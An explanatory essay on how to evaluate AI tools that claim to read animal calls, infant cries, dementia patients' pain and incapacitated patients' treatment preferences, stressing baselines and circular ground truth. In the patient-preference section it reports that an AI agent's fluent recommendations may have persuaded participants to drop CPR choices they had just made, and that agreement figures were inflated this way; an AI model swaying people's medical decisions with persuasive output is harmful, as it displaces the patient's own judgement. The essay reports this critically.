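A translation can be consistent and still be wrong, as the Welsh puzzle shows. Without the sentence about sharks eating sharks, we know only that *siarc* eats *eog* and *eog* eats *bennog*. This fits sharks, salmon and herring, but it fits salmon, herring and mysids equally well. The second translation gets every animal wrong, yet all its sentences are true and consistent. Only a new fact or a look at the fish could expose the mistake, however many times the Welsh speaker repeated the two statements.

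Goldwasser and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with two beings who talk through a faulty translator and both find the conversation perfectly natural. They think millions of fluent translations that stay consistent over time would be a good sign of success. This test would rule out many wrong translators, but it can't rule out one whose errors preserve all the relations between messages.

### The shuffle test

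Paradise and colleagues, all three of whom also worked on the earlier theory, propose a way to catch a translator that makes things up. A translator that receives a whole conversation can invent a coherent story. So they have it translate each turn without seeing the others, then put the English turns back in their original order. A second language model judges whether this version or a scrambled one makes more sense.

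Suppose a company has a whale translator and 100 recorded exchanges of five turns each. Five turns can be put in 119 wrong orders, and the examiners pick one at random for each exchange. If the translator ignores the clicks and invents each turn, its second sentence is no more closely connected to its first than to its fourth, so the judge can only guess and should prefer the true order in about 50 of the 100 exchanges. A judge who is guessing would prefer the true order in 59 or more exchanges about 4% of the time, so 59 is a reasonable pass mark. Guessing would produce 70 or more about once in 25,000 tests.

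The 100 exchanges must all be different. Ten exchanges scrambled ten ways each also give 100 comparisons, but one lucky translation could count ten times. The company should also use recordings that played no part in building the translator. If it tried 1,000 useless translators on the same 100 exchanges, about 44 would score 59 or more. Separate recordings matter because Paradise and colleagues suggest that the score could help train translators as well as test them.

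The researchers tested the method on languages where they could check the translations. Fifteen language models translated Wikipedia articles from ten languages with little written material online. Ranking the models by shuffle score gave nearly the same order as comparing their translations with English versions of the articles (a correlation of 0.96, where 1 is perfect). The match was much looser for single articles, at 0.54. The researchers also had GPT-5 invent ten alien languages, including one for creatures that speak by rearranging organs in orbit around their bodies. For these languages, the correlation between the two rankings of the models was 0.78.

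These results suggest that the test can distinguish better translators from worse ones when the speakers have a language, but they include no animal data. The translators of the alien languages received a long description of each language and its speakers, which nobody can supply for whales.

A translator can pass this test and still be wrong. Suppose whales usually use one kind of coda when they meet, then a second, then a third. A translator that turns these into "Hello", "How was your dive?" and "See you later" would get an excellent score, because the English makes sense only in that order. But the codas might really mean "Who is there?", "Keep close" and "Danger has passed". The score would show that the translator had picked up the order of the codas, not their meaning. Paradise and colleagues give a simpler case, in which every turn starts with a number higher than the last and the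 translator gets only the numbers right. They point out that anyone reading the output would notice this error. "See you later" would not look odd to a reader, so researchers would need to check whether the whales then part.

A perfect translator can also fail. Paradise and colleagues imagine a herd of cows that repeat "I'm here. Where are you?", with an occasional "I'm hungry". These calls make equal sense in any order, so the score would stay near 50 even if every word were translated correctly. Many real animal signals could be like this. Pardo and colleagues suggest that elephants may combine several messages in a single rumble, where people would say them one after another. A low score could therefore mean either that the translator is bad or that the animal's calls have no meaningful order.

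Paradise and colleagues see the test partly as a way to spare animals from playback. They calculate that if one recording costs 1/2,400 as much as one experiment, researchers could spend a quarter of the money, all of it on recordings, and get a translator at most about 0.05 worse on a scale from 0 to 1. But the researchers choose which measure of error the scale uses, and if they choose the shuffle score, the guarantee also covers the greeting translator. The team also lists exceptions where experiments may be especially valuable, including questions about what would have happened otherwise. Whether an elephant would have come if the call had been for her cousin is one such question.

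### The case against expecting a translation

In a 2023 essay in *Current Biology*, Yovel and the biologist Oded Rechavi described what they called the Doctor Dolittle challenge. They argued that talking to animals would mean using the animal's own signals, in several different contexts, and getting the response that another member of its species would get. The prize criteria follow this closely. A robot bee that performs the waggle dance can send real bees towards food, but it meets the challenge in only one context. Yovel and Rechavi doubted that AI alone would meet the challenge in full. Software can match calls to situations, but people choose and name the situations, and they may miss those that matter to a bat or a whale. If an animal's calls mostly concern food, mates and danger, researchers won't find a conversation in them by using more computing power.

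Several field researchers share these doubts. The bdnews24 article *Can AI really help us 'talk' to animals?* (2026) reports their interviews with The Guardian. Stephanie King, who studies dolphins at the University of Bristol, thinks the wish to "speak dolphin" does the animals a disservice and pushes scientists towards premature claims. Joyce Poole, who co-wrote the elephant study with Pardo, finds the goal of talking to animals "kind of gimmicky". Luke Rendell, a marine mammal researcher at the University of St Andrews, objects to organisations that treat decoding as inevitable. He warns that overreach has damaged the field's reputation before.

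The projects have answers to some of this. David Gruber, who founded Project CETI, told Atmos that his more immediate goal is learning to listen. Goldwasser and colleagues accept that whales may talk about things English has no words for. They define a good translation as one that a mermaid fluent in both languages would give, and she might sometimes have to write "(something about echolocation)". Yovel himself said in June 2026 that the competition's entrants had moved from studying animal "words" to studying "sentences". Jeremy Coller, who funds the prize, is certain someone will "crack the code by 2030".

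Coller offers no evidence for the date beyond the speed of AI progress. That progress helps with sorting calls and finding patterns, where there are plenty of recordings to learn from. It helps much less with finding out how a call affects the animal that hears it, because researchers still have to find the right elephant, hide a loudspeaker and wait a week. King has her students match photographs of dolphins' fins by eye, although software could do it, because they notice more about the animals' behaviour that way. But the sceptics haven't shown that whale calls contain nothing to translate. Their strongest point is that nobody has yet translated one coda and confirmed the translation with whales.

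### Apps and buttons for pets

Gizmodo reported in 2025 that Baidu, China's largest search engine, had filed a patent for a system that would analyse a cat's sounds, determine its emotional state and turn this into a message in human language. A cat's sounds may well carry some information about its state, but a language model would have to supply everything in the message beyond the emotion. The Guardian's *New Research Centre to Explore How AI Can Help Humans 'Speak'* (2025) reports that a centre at the London School of Economics plans to study the risk that such output misleads owners. An app that turns a sick cat's cry into a cheerful remark could delay a visit to the vet.

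Some dogs press buttons that play recorded words. Pilcher (2026), in *We're now close to cracking the secret language of animals*, describes Mr Waffles, a Yorkshire terrier who presses a button that plays a swear word when his owner disagrees that he is hungry. Whoever programmed the button chose that word. A dog can learn that one button leads to a walk and another makes people laugh, and pressing the first may be a good way to ask for a walk. Pilcher thinks this is at best a dog using human language, not a translation of the dog's own.

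An owner could test the app that displays "I want to stay here" when a dog whines at the front door. Each time the dog whines, she opens the door before looking at the app and notes whether he goes out. Suppose he goes out 80 times in 100. An app that always displayed "I want to go out" would be right 80 times without using the whine, so a score of 80 would not show that the app can interpret whines. The app would need at least 87 before luck became an unlikely explanation. She can learn what the dog wants by opening the door, but a score of 87 would also let her conclude that the whines differ and that the app can detect the difference.

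## Checking readings of infants' cries and patients' pain

An owner who thinks a dog wants to go out can open the door and see whether it does. A parent can test a guess that a crying baby is hungry by offering a feed, but the result is harder to interpret. A baby who stops crying at the breast may have been hungry, cold or lonely, because a feed also brings warmth and company. If the parent writes down "hungry" and a developer trains an app on that note, the app learns the parent's interpretation of the cry, which may be wrong.

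For most software that interprets infants' cries or patients' pain, the ground truth (the record used to check the answers) is circular. Adults label the recordings, the software learns to reproduce the labels, and the developer then measures its accuracy against more labels of the same kind. A score of 90% shows that the software agrees with the adults, who may be wrong. According to the review *The significance of an infant's cry*, researchers who classify cries by need usually take the labels from the experience and observation of parents or caregivers.

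### From a cry to the word "hungry"

To classify a cry, an app records a few seconds of sound. Software then measures features such as the cry's length, pitch and roughness (a harsh quality caused by irregular vibration of the vocal folds), and a program trained on labelled recordings picks the category that best fits those measurements.

The app *Cry Analyzer: CryDecoder* records for 5 to 10 seconds and returns "Hungry", "Tired", "Gassy" or "Fussy" with a confidence level. Another app, *Cry Analyzer · Baby Translator*, advertises that experts tagged its training recordings. FIRSTASCENT makes the best-documented claim for its *Cry Analyzer*, which has over 3 million users. The company says that it analysed more than 20,000 recordings and that the app is over 80% accurate, but the App Store listing doesn't explain how anyone knew why those babies were crying.

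FIRSTASCENT also tells parents that the app will become more accurate if they report the baby's emotional state. Suppose a father believes his daughter's evening cries mean hunger and reports this every night. The app will learn to display "hungry" in response to cries like hers, even if she only wants him to pick her up, and he will feel that it has confirmed his judgement.

### Can anyone hear why a baby is crying?

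For *Infant cries convey both stable and dynamic information about age and identity* (2023), Lockhart-Bouron, Anikin and colleagues recorded 24 babies at home in France, in 48-hour sessions at up to four ages from 15 days to three and a half months. Parents noted why they thought the baby was crying, what they tried and what worked. The team labelled each cry as hunger, isolation or discomfort according to the action that stopped it. These labels matched the parents' opinion in 75% of cases.

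That 75% may overstate the parents' accuracy. A mother who suspects hunger will probably offer a feed first, and if the feed soothes the baby for some other reason, her guess still counts as a match. Even so, a label based partly on the baby's response is better than one based only on the mother's guess.

The researchers measured ten features of 39,201 single cries and trained a random forest, the kind of program the elephant researchers used, to identify the cause of each cry. They tested it on cries from recording sessions not used in training, so that it couldn't succeed by recognising background noise. It picked the right cause 36% of the time, when guessing among the three causes would give 33%. With the parents' opinions as labels, the figure was 35%. In case each baby signalled the causes differently, the team also trained the program on one baby at a time, which gave an average of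 38%. The program was much better at using the same ten measurements to identify which of the 24 babies was crying. It was right 28% of the time, when guessing would give about 4%.

People did no better than the software. In one experiment, 102 adults listened to 69 cries from a single baby and learned the supposed cause after each one. They then classified new cries from that baby correctly 35% of the time. Parents did about as well as everyone else.

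These sounds averaged less than a second, and the team left out the few cries that parents attributed to pain. A longer recording might contain more information, for example in its pauses. *Speech transformer models for extracting information from baby cries* (Bonafos, Rouch and colleagues, 2025) used recordings from the same laboratory that averaged 51 seconds. It processed them with five large models that others had trained on speech and everyday sounds, and always tested the classifier on a baby whose cries were not in its training data. Accuracy rose to between 41% and 46%, and two of the five models beat chance by the paper's criterion. Bonafos and colleagues still "remain unconvinced" that the method identifies causes. Hungry babies may have been more upset on average than lonely ones, in which case the software was detecting distress.

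*ChildVox* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on the cries from the 2023 study and found no such improvement. The models scored 0.30 to 0.33 on macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives each category equal weight. Random guessing would achieve about the same.

Much higher figures often come from weaker data. Bonafos and colleagues tested models on Donate a Cry, a public collection of 457 recordings, and the models identified the cause of the cry correctly 84–86% of the time. The team called this result unreliable because nobody knows which baby is in which recording. The software may have been recognising individual babies rather than the cause of their cries, just as the elephant software might have been recognising callers. The labels are also so uneven that Feng and colleagues merged them into "hunger" and "other". Their six models had macro-F1 scores of 0.42 to 0.50. A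 program that always gives the more common answer would score below 0.5 on this measure, even if its accuracy was high.

Another collection, Dunstan Baby, sorts cries into types such as "Neh" for hungry and "Owh" for sleepy. Lockhart-Bouron and colleagues report that a company created it commercially without validating the categories, and that one team found only 83 usable cries in it. Software can sort these cries very well, but if people chose the labels by listening for "neh", a program that detects "neh" will match their labels whether or not the babies were hungry.

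Cries seem to contain information about pain. Bonafos and colleagues also had recordings of 25 babies, some made during vaccinations and some during baths, and the five models distinguished the two 68–80% of the time. A record that a baby was being vaccinated is a far better label than someone's opinion about why it cried, although the models may also have picked up differences in background sound between a clinic and a bathroom. An app might therefore be justified in displaying "very upset", but the evidence so far doesn't support "hungry".

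### Listening for illness

Some researchers avoid the circularity by using cries to look for disease. Zayed, Hasasneh and Tadj (2023), in *Infant Cry Signal Diagnostic System Using Deep Learning and Fused Features*, trained software on cries from newborns with sepsis or respiratory distress syndrome, a breathing disorder. Doctors can diagnose these conditions without interpreting the cry, so the training labels do not depend on how the cry sounds.

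Software trained to tell sick babies from healthy ones by their cries could learn to recognise the hum of a ventilator instead, if the sick babies were recorded in intensive care and the healthy ones in a quiet ward. Testing it in a different hospital would help to expose this. Even when the software works, its output describes the baby's body, as a thermometer reading does, and not what the baby wants.

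### Pain scores for people with dementia

People with advanced dementia often can't tell anyone that they are in pain, so staff have to judge from how they look and behave. PainChek, the best-known app for this purpose, automates part of that judgement. *Evaluation of the psychometric properties of PainChek in older general hospital patients* describes how it works. A carer scans the person's face for three seconds, and software looks for nine facial signs of pain. The carer then marks which of 33 other signs, covering voice, movement, behaviour, activity and body, are present. Each sign present adds one point. A total of 0–6 means no pain, 7–11 mild pain, 12–15 moderate pain and 16 or more severe pain.

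The AI therefore contributes at most nine of the 42 points. The face scan can't produce a result above "mild" without the carer's answers, which can produce any result from "none" to "severe" on their own. Examiners could measure how much the scan matters by substituting another resident's face, as in the tests of communication aids, and counting how often the pain category changes.

Researchers have mostly checked PainChek against other scales that rely on observers. In *Evaluation of the Psychometric Properties of PainChek® in UK Aged Care Residents*, Babicova, Cross and colleagues (2021) compared it with the Abbey Pain Scale in 302 paired assessments. For each pair, a researcher and a nurse scored the same resident without seeing each other's results. The assessments covered 22 residents, so they provide much less independent evidence than assessments of 302 different residents would.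 PainChek reports "strong agreement" with the Abbey scale in its American study too.

A score on the Abbey scale is itself a trained nurse's opinion. *Pain in non-communicative older adults beyond dementia* says the nurse scores six indicators in about a minute, including vocalisation, facial expression and changes in body language. PainChek covers many of the same signs, so the two should agree to some extent even if both mistake fear for pain. *Psychometric properties of pain measurements for people living with dementia*, a systematic review, found only limited evidence for the Abbey scale overall, but very good evidence that different nurses give similar scores. This agreement doesn't show that the nurses are right, but it is useful because a resident's treatment shouldn't depend on who is on shift.

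The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised PainChek Adult in October 2025 as a prescription device for nonverbal nursing-home residents with moderate to severe dementia. The order puts the app in Class II and requires the manufacturer to test its accuracy against "a relevant clinical reference standard", which could be an observer's scale. The label must state that the app is not a stand-alone diagnostic tool and that staff should interpret the result alongside all other clinical information. PainChek also has clearance in Europe, Australia, Singapore and the UK. The FDA's order covers only adults. The company sells a separate app for infants, and The Market Online reported before the FDA's decision that this app had approval in several markets but not in the United States.

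### What 90% agreement with nurses can mean

Imagine that software and nurses each decide whether 100 patients are in pain. The software agrees with the nurses about 90 patients, and the nurses are right about 70. The software's accuracy depends on how many of the ten disagreements the nurses got right.

| Where the software disagrees with the nurses | Right when it agrees | Right when it disagrees | True accuracy |
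|---|---|---|---|
| Only where the nurses are wrong | 70 | 10 | 80% |
| In the same proportion everywhere (7 where they are right, 3 where they are wrong) | 63 | 3 | 66% |
| Only where the nurses are right | 60 | 0 | 60% |

The software's true accuracy could therefore be anywhere from 60% to 80%, although the advertised figure would be 90% in every case. In general, if *a* is the rate of agreement and *q* is the nurses' accuracy, the software's accuracy lies between *q* − (1 − *a*) and *q* + (1 − *a*). Software that always agreed with the nurses would be right 70% of the time. To be more accurate than the nurses, it has to disagree with them sometimes, and the developer's test would count each disagreement as an error.

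The ten disputed patients deserve the closest attention. If a specialist examined them and found that the software was right about seven, its true accuracy would be 74%. But this calculation assumes that the nurses are right 70% of the time, and researchers can check that only against evidence that doesn't come from nurses.

### Contented pigs and sad dogs

In *Classification of pig calls produced from birth to slaughter* (2022), Briefer, Sypherd and colleagues labelled pigs' calls by context, as Suresh Neethirajan does with his recordings of farm animals. They had 7,414 calls from 411 pigs in 19 kinds of situation, and used what they call "intuitive inference" to classify each situation as positive or negative. They counted situations as positive if pigs approach them and they would help pigs survive and breed in nature, such as nursing and huddling, and as negative if pigs avoid them, such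 as isolation and fights.

Labelling a call by the situation in which it was made is more objective than judging whether a grunt sounds happy. But a piglet at the udder may be losing its place to a stronger sibling, and its call will still be labelled positive. Briefer and colleagues acknowledge that some calls that didn't fit the pattern may have been mislabelled.

Their neural network, which worked from pictures of the sound, matched the positive or negative label 91.5% of the time. A program that always answered "negative" would score 69%, because that share of the calls was negative. The team also divided the calls at random into training and test sets, which could put calls from the same pig in both. A simpler method, using four measurements of each call, scored 85% on the calls used to build it but only 62% on others, when chance was about 50%. The network used much more of the sound,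 so it may really be better, but a test on new pigs at a new farm would be more convincing.

Lefèvre, Sypherd and Briefer (2025), in *Machine learning algorithms can predict emotional valence across ungulate vocalizations*, extended the idea to seven species of hoofed animals, using labels supported by earlier studies of the animals' behaviour. Their program was right 89.5% of the time. This was a modest improvement over always answering "negative", since about 81% of the test calls were negative.

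An experiment with dogs shows how much the choice of label can matter. In *Investigating the capabilities of large vision language models in dog emotion recognition* (2025), Martvel, Zamansky and colleagues tested general-purpose AI models from 2024 and 2025 on two sets of pictures. The first came from the internet, and its compiler had labelled each dog angry, happy, sad or relaxed. The second, taken in a laboratory, showed the faces of Labradors that were either expecting food or frustrated because they couldn't reach it. The models did moderately well on the internet pictures, but none was right more than 60% of the time on the Labradors, where guessing would give 50%.

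The Labradors' faces did contain information, since an earlier program trained on such pictures had reached 89%. The general-purpose models seem to have relied on the scenery instead. When the researchers pasted the internet dogs onto new backgrounds, one model called them "sad" more often in a clinic or behind bars, and "happy" or "relaxed" more often on grass or a sofa. People who label photographs may make the same associations, in which case a model can agree with them about a dog's feelings because both are responding to the background.

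### Choosing a better ground truth

The available ground truths are not equally good. The table lists them from strongest to weakest.

| Ground truth | Example | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Response to relief, compared with a dummy treatment | Pain scores fall further after a painkiller than after a dummy pill | A drug that makes someone drowsy also relaxes the face |
| Known situation | A vaccination, or food placed out of reach | Individuals react differently, and places look and sound different |
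| Physiological change | Faster heartbeat, altered brain activity | Excitement and effort cause similar changes |
| Human opinion | A nurse's score or a parent's guess | Observers can share a mistake |

Observers' opinions come last because they reflect the observer as well as the patient. *Dark Triad Traits Affect the Perception of Emotions in Animal Calls* found that listeners' personality traits influence the emotions they hear in piglets' calls. Averaging many people's opinions reduces the effect of such individual differences but doesn't correct a mistaken belief that they all share.

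Physiological measurements don't depend on anyone's opinion, but they show how agitated the body is more reliably than they show why. *How can cry acoustics associate newborns' distress levels* compared cries with brain activity, oxygen levels and a behaviour scale, and used them to classify the level of distress. Such measurements are suited to that task, but they would be a poor way to distinguish hunger from loneliness.

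Knowing the situation gives better evidence of what caused a cry or expression, especially when researchers control the situation. *From facial expressions to algorithms*, a review of pain recognition in animals, points out that researchers can record the same animal with and without a painful stimulus, which takes account of differences between individuals. The evidence is weaker when somebody has only judged the situation to be unpleasant, because that judgement is another opinion.

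The first check is whether treatment brings relief, because what matters to the patient is whether treatment would help. This check needs a comparison, since babies can stop crying and pain can ease without treatment. Suppose doctors aren't sure whether a group of residents need a painkiller. They could give each resident the drug in one week and a dummy pill in another, in random order, without telling the carers which is which. If the average pain score falls by five points with the drug and four with the dummy, only the one-point difference is evidence that the drug worked. If a resident's score doesn't fall at all, she may not have been in pain, or the drug may not work on her pain. Doctors should also plan how to treat anyone who gets worse during the test.

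*Artificial Intelligence and Metazoan Nervous Systems*, a 2026 review, notes that a good response to painkillers doesn't show that equal steps on a pain scale reflect equal differences in what the patient feels. A fall from 16 to 12 may bring more or less relief than a fall from 12 to 8.

A person's own report would be better than anything in the table, and researchers can get one by testing the software on people who can speak. De and Pavuluri (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Robustness*, used recordings of volunteers who read neutral sentences with one hand in cold or warm water and rated their own pain. A simple program using only the sound of the voice ranked a painful recording above a pain-free one only about 62% of the time. PainChek's developers could run a similar test with people in the early stages of dementia, who can still describe their pain. A bad result would be a strong reason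 to doubt the app, but a good one would not guarantee that it works in the later stages, when the disease may have changed how a person's face shows pain.

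## Checking predictions of what an incapacitated patient would choose

People with early dementia can still say how they want doctors to treat them once they can no longer answer, but few do so in enough detail. Someone else then has to work out what the patient would have chosen, and several research groups want software to help.

Suppose a 74-year-old man is unconscious after a stroke, and doctors ask his daughter whether to attempt cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) if his heart stops. Doctors call her his surrogate. Under the standard of substituted judgement, she should decide as he would have decided, even if she would want something different for herself. The main alternative is the best interests standard, under which she should choose what would be best for him overall.

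In an advance directive, a person states which treatments they would accept if they lost capacity, so the views in it are known to be the patient's own. But Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* that decades of campaigns have persuaded too few people to write one. A directive may also be years old, not cover the illness in question or be filed at another hospital.

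In 2006 Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler pooled 16 studies in which patients and their surrogates answered the same questions, mostly about imagined illnesses. The surrogates predicted the patient's choice correctly 68% of the time. Surrogates were no more accurate when the patient had picked them for the role or had discussed such choices with them.

Some of the errors come from surrogates' own wishes. The daughter may sincerely mistake some of her own wishes for her father's. Healthcare Economist summarises an experiment in which people chose treatments for imagined patients. When the patient's wishes were unclear, participants tended to choose what they would want themselves. Psychiatric News' *Personal Values Affect Decisions About Life-Sustaining Care for Older Patients* (2026) describes a study that also linked surrogates' recommendations to their own values, and to their assumptions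 about what life with dementia is like.

### What the predictors would use

In 2014 the bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler argued for a patient preference predictor (PPP). It would use a large survey in which people say what treatment they would want in various situations and give details such as their age and sex. If 70% of respondents like the father said they would decline CPR in his situation, the PPP would estimate a 70% chance that he would have declined it too.

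Critics objected that this tells the daughter about men like her father and not about him. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* proposed a personalised version, or P4, in response. Developers would fine-tune a language model, which means training an existing model further on a smaller set of texts. These would come from the patient or describe him, and could include emails, blog posts, medical records, questionnaires and his browsing history. The team hopes the model would then answer treatment questions as he would have.

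Earp and colleagues, who include Rid and Wendler, say they have not yet finished a detailed prototype. The National University of Singapore is also developing P4. NUS Medicine's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)* describes a "patient co-pilot" that would learn from a person's responses to medical scenarios, so the patient would have to start using it while well enough to answer.

### Two scores to beat

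The usual check is a held-out test. Researchers ask people who can still answer to make a series of choices, give the software some of their answers or records, and have it predict the withheld answers. The material given to the software must not reveal those answers. If a participant's emails include "I told the hospital no CPR", a correct prediction about CPR shows only that the software can find a stated preference.

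The resulting score means little by itself. If 140 of the 200 patients in a test would decline CPR and 60 would want it, a program that always predicts the most common choice is right 70% of the time without using any information about individual patients. Two predictors that both score 75% would each beat that program by five percentage points.

| Method | Right about the 140 who decline | Right about the 60 who want CPR | Overall |
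|---|---|---|---|
| Always predict "decline" | 140 | 0 | 70% |
| Predictor A | 135 | 15 | 75% |
| Predictor B | 105 | 45 | 75% |

If doctors followed predictor A, they would deny CPR to 45 people who wanted it and impose it on five who didn't. If they followed predictor B, they would deny it to 15 who wanted it and impose it on 35 who didn't. Which predictor is better depends on how bad each mistake is. A patient resuscitated against his wishes may recover enough to complain, but one who dies for lack of CPR can't. Developers should therefore report accuracy separately for patients who make the less common choice, since they have the most to gain from a personal prediction.

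The other necessary baseline is a prediction from another patient's record. Researchers give the software the record of someone else of the same age, sex and state of health, and compare its prediction with the original patient's choice. If predictor B still scores about 75%, it is relying on those shared facts and the emails add nothing to its accuracy. It is then a PPP, even if its developers call it something else. If its predictions depended entirely on details unique to each record, the swap would reduce its score to about 54%, because it would still predict "decline" and "want" in the same proportions, but for the wrong people.

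*Prompts to Proxies* (2025) sets a similar standard for any system that imitates people's opinions. It describes a method that reproduces survey answers without using real individuals' profiles. Systems that use personal data are more expensive and intrude more on privacy, so they should score higher than a method that uses none.

### Seventy per cent, twice

Georg Starke, Ralf Jox and colleagues trained machine-learning programs on a survey of 1,811 people in Switzerland and published the results in *NEJM AI* in 2025. Earp and colleagues quote a mean accuracy of up to 70.6%, which the developers describe as comparable to or better than typical estimates for surrogates. They call the system P4-like, although a program that learns from a survey of many people is closer to a PPP.

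An accuracy of 70.6% is well above chance if the participants' choices split evenly, but if 70% gave the same answer, always predicting that answer would do almost as well. The comparison with surrogates is also weak, because the surrogates in the 2006 review were answering different questions about different patients. A fair comparison would have each participant's own surrogate predict that participant's answers to the same questions.

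GPT-4, a language model from 2023, reached almost the same figure. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng tested it on 50 simulated patients derived from the answers of real people with cancer. The questions came from a discrete choice experiment, in which people choose repeatedly between treatments that differ in several respects. Given some of a patient's choices, GPT-4 predicted others correctly 70.5% of the time, and 69.9% of the time when Cheng randomised the sample questions.

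In another experiment, GPT-4's accuracy was 53% with five sample choices and 64% with ten, then levelled off. If each question offered two treatments, guessing would score 50%, so with five examples GPT-4 did barely better than chance. It also did better when the treatments differed more obviously. Patients probably agree with each other most on those questions, and surrogates probably need the least help with them.

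Newer models may score higher than GPT-4, but the more serious problem is whose preferences the score reflects. *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?*, a May 2026 follow-up by Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues, describes the earlier result as predicting average choices from data in which patients' preferences were alike. The researchers set out to test whether a model can also predict the choices of individuals whose preferences differ. A substituted judgement requires that ability, since the daughter could look up the average choice herself.

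Evidence from a related task is discouraging. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) tested whether language models could predict a person's decisions about who should receive a donated kidney after seeing 20 of that person's other decisions. The examples produced little or no consistent improvement. A small neural network fitted to the same 20 decisions was right 82.4% of the time when people had to choose, and 76.1% when they could also be undecided. The examples therefore contained enough information to predict a person's other decisions, but the language models made little use of it. Fine-tuning might work better than showing a model examples, but a P4 should have to beat a simple program given the same data.

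Earp and colleagues are more hopeful because of a study that gave language models transcripts of two-hour interviews with 1,052 people. The models then predicted each person's answers to a general social survey. They matched the real answers about 85% as often as people matched their own answers two weeks apart. Earp and colleagues write that 85% accuracy "would be much better than most human surrogates", but the study's figure is relative to how consistently people answer, so the models' actual accuracy was lower. If people repeat 80% of their own answers, a model that does 85% as well is right 68% of the time, which is the average score for surrogates.

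### How 75% became 87%

*Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (Sim, Foong and colleagues, 2026) reports a more impressive headline figure for ACPAgent, a prototype from Singapore built on the 2024 model GPT-4o. Fifteen people aged 40 and over told the agent what they valued in daily life, what they wanted from medical care, and how much pain and expense they would accept to live longer. They then considered five situations, from a treatable infection to the last weeks of life with relatives arguing about CPR. In each, they recorded whether they would want CPR, read the agent's recommendation and reasons, and said whether they agreed with the recommendation.

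The participants agreed in 65 of 75 cases (86.7%), but they did so after they had read the agent's argument. The paper also lists every choice they had made beforehand, which allows a stricter comparison.

| Measure | Score |
|---|---|
| Participant agreed after reading the recommendation | 65 of 75 (86.7%) |
| Recommendation matched the choice already made | 56 of 75 (74.7%) |
| Commonest choice in each situation | 53 of 75 (70.7%) |
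| Another participant's choice, picked at random | about 58% |

The score for predicting the most common choice is slightly too high, because each person's own choice helped determine which choice was most common. Leaving that choice out lowers the score to about 49. The agent scored higher than this baseline, and clearly higher than a random participant's choice.

The agent had an advantage, though, because from the second situation onwards its instructions included the participant's previous choice. It recommended that choice again in 57 of those 60 cases. It was right 44 times, while always repeating the previous choice would have been right 43 times. Participants changed their minds 17 times, and the agent anticipated two of those changes. One participant remarked that it "just followed what I want".

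Sim and colleagues built the agent to find out what people would want from such a system, and it served that purpose. Their study isn't good evidence that AI can predict a patient's choice in a new situation, which is when a surrogate would need it. NUS Medicine cites "86.7% agreement between participants and the system" for an early prototype, but doesn't explain that participants saw the system's answer before agreeing with it.

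In nine of the 19 cases where the agent contradicted a participant's choice, the participant then said that the agent's decision matched their own. The agent's reasons may have helped them think, or its fluency may have persuaded them to drop a view they had held a minute earlier. This matters for a proposal by Ballantyne and Style, which Earp and colleagues welcome, that a P4 could draft an advance directive for a person to correct and approve. A patient who checks the draft becomes its author, just as Tobias Weinberg became the author of a phrase from his own language model by accepting it. To keep the software from supplying the opinion as well as the words, the form should record the patient's choice before displaying the prediction.

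### A dozen patients and their surrogates

An August 2026 study of "dilemma training" compared how well an AI and surrogates, the people who would otherwise decide, predicted patients' choices. Across 12 patient-surrogate pairs, the AI predicted 81.7% of the choices correctly, while surrogates predicted 55.0% alone and 61.7% with the AI's help. These percentages are consistent with 49, 33 and 37 correct predictions out of 60, which would be five choices per patient.

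Sixty answers give a rough estimate. If they were independent, the AI's true accuracy could plausibly be from 70% to 89%, and the unaided surrogates' from 43% to 67%. But a patient who refuses one treatment will often refuse the next, so researchers learn less from five answers by one patient than from one answer by each of five patients. If this overlap halved the information, the AI's range would widen to 65%–92%.

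If the answers were independent, luck would produce a lead as large as the AI's 16 answers over unaided surrogates less than 2% of the time, even under the least favourable assumption about which answers each got wrong. But four surrogates who each got four more answers wrong than the AI would account for the whole lead. The surrogates also did worse than the 68% average in earlier research. The questions may have been unusually hard or these surrogates unusually poor at them, and in either case the AI's lead might be smaller with other questions or surrogates.

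The benefit of the AI's help is much less certain, because it is a difference of only four answers. In the most favourable case, the help corrected four mistakes and caused none. Even then, if the help made no difference, four changed answers would all go in the same direction by chance one time in eight.

Surrogates who copied every prediction would have gained 16 correct answers instead of four. If they couldn't tell which predictions to trust, a gain of four suggests that they followed the AI in about a quarter of the cases where it disagreed with them. They had some reason to resist. A daughter has known her father for decades, and nobody can tell her whether a given prediction is one of the 49 correct ones or one of the 11 wrong ones. She may also have based her answer on what she could bear to authorise rather than on what he would choose. Recording each surrogate's answer and confidence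 before and after the prediction would help to distinguish these explanations.

The 81.7% needs to be compared with the same baselines as any other score. If 48 of the 60 choices were the most common ones, a program that always predicted the most common choice would score 80%. If the AI did nearly as well when given another patient's record, its lead over surrogates would show that surrogates misjudge what most people want. That would be useful to know, but it wouldn't show that the AI understands individuals.

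### Answers about an illness nobody has yet

Most of these tests compare a prediction with what someone says about an imagined illness, but people often adapt to disabilities they expected to find unbearable. The father might have said at 60 that he would rather die than depend on a nurse, then found at 74 that he could enjoy his days while depending on one. A predictor that matched his answer at 60 would pass the test but could still misrepresent his views at 74.

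Answers also depend on what people picture. One of the Singapore participants complained that the situations didn't specify how much she would suffer. She said she would ask for CPR because she was assuming she would return to normal, but would refuse it if she was going to spend the rest of her life in intensive care with a tube. Nine of the 15 participants revised at least one stated preference during the workshop. A predictor can't be expected to match a person's answers more reliably than the person repeats them, so researchers should repeat the questions some weeks later and report how often people give the same answers.

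Earp and colleagues accept that no test can settle whether a prediction is correct. An incapacitated patient can't confirm it, and may have left no record of the relevant view. If doctors withhold treatment and he dies, nobody can ask him afterwards, and if he recovers, the illness may have changed what he wants. Earp and colleagues suggest also studying people close to losing capacity, who at least know something about the illness. Researchers would compare a prediction based on earlier data with what these patients say shortly before losing capacity and, where possible, after they recover.

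A P4 is also hard to test because Earp and colleagues don't want it to reproduce every choice a patient would have made. If someone refuses a drip only because he is terrified of needles, they think the fear shouldn't decide his treatment while he is unconscious, and the P4 should look for what fits his deeper values. That is sensible in the case of needles, but it could let a developer excuse almost any mistake. If a patient in a held-out test refuses a drip and the P4 predicts that he would accept it, the researchers will count an error, and the developer can reply that the P4 was right about his values. To prevent this, researchers should ask patients in advance which of their own choices they would want others to overrule.

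### Accurate for the wrong reasons

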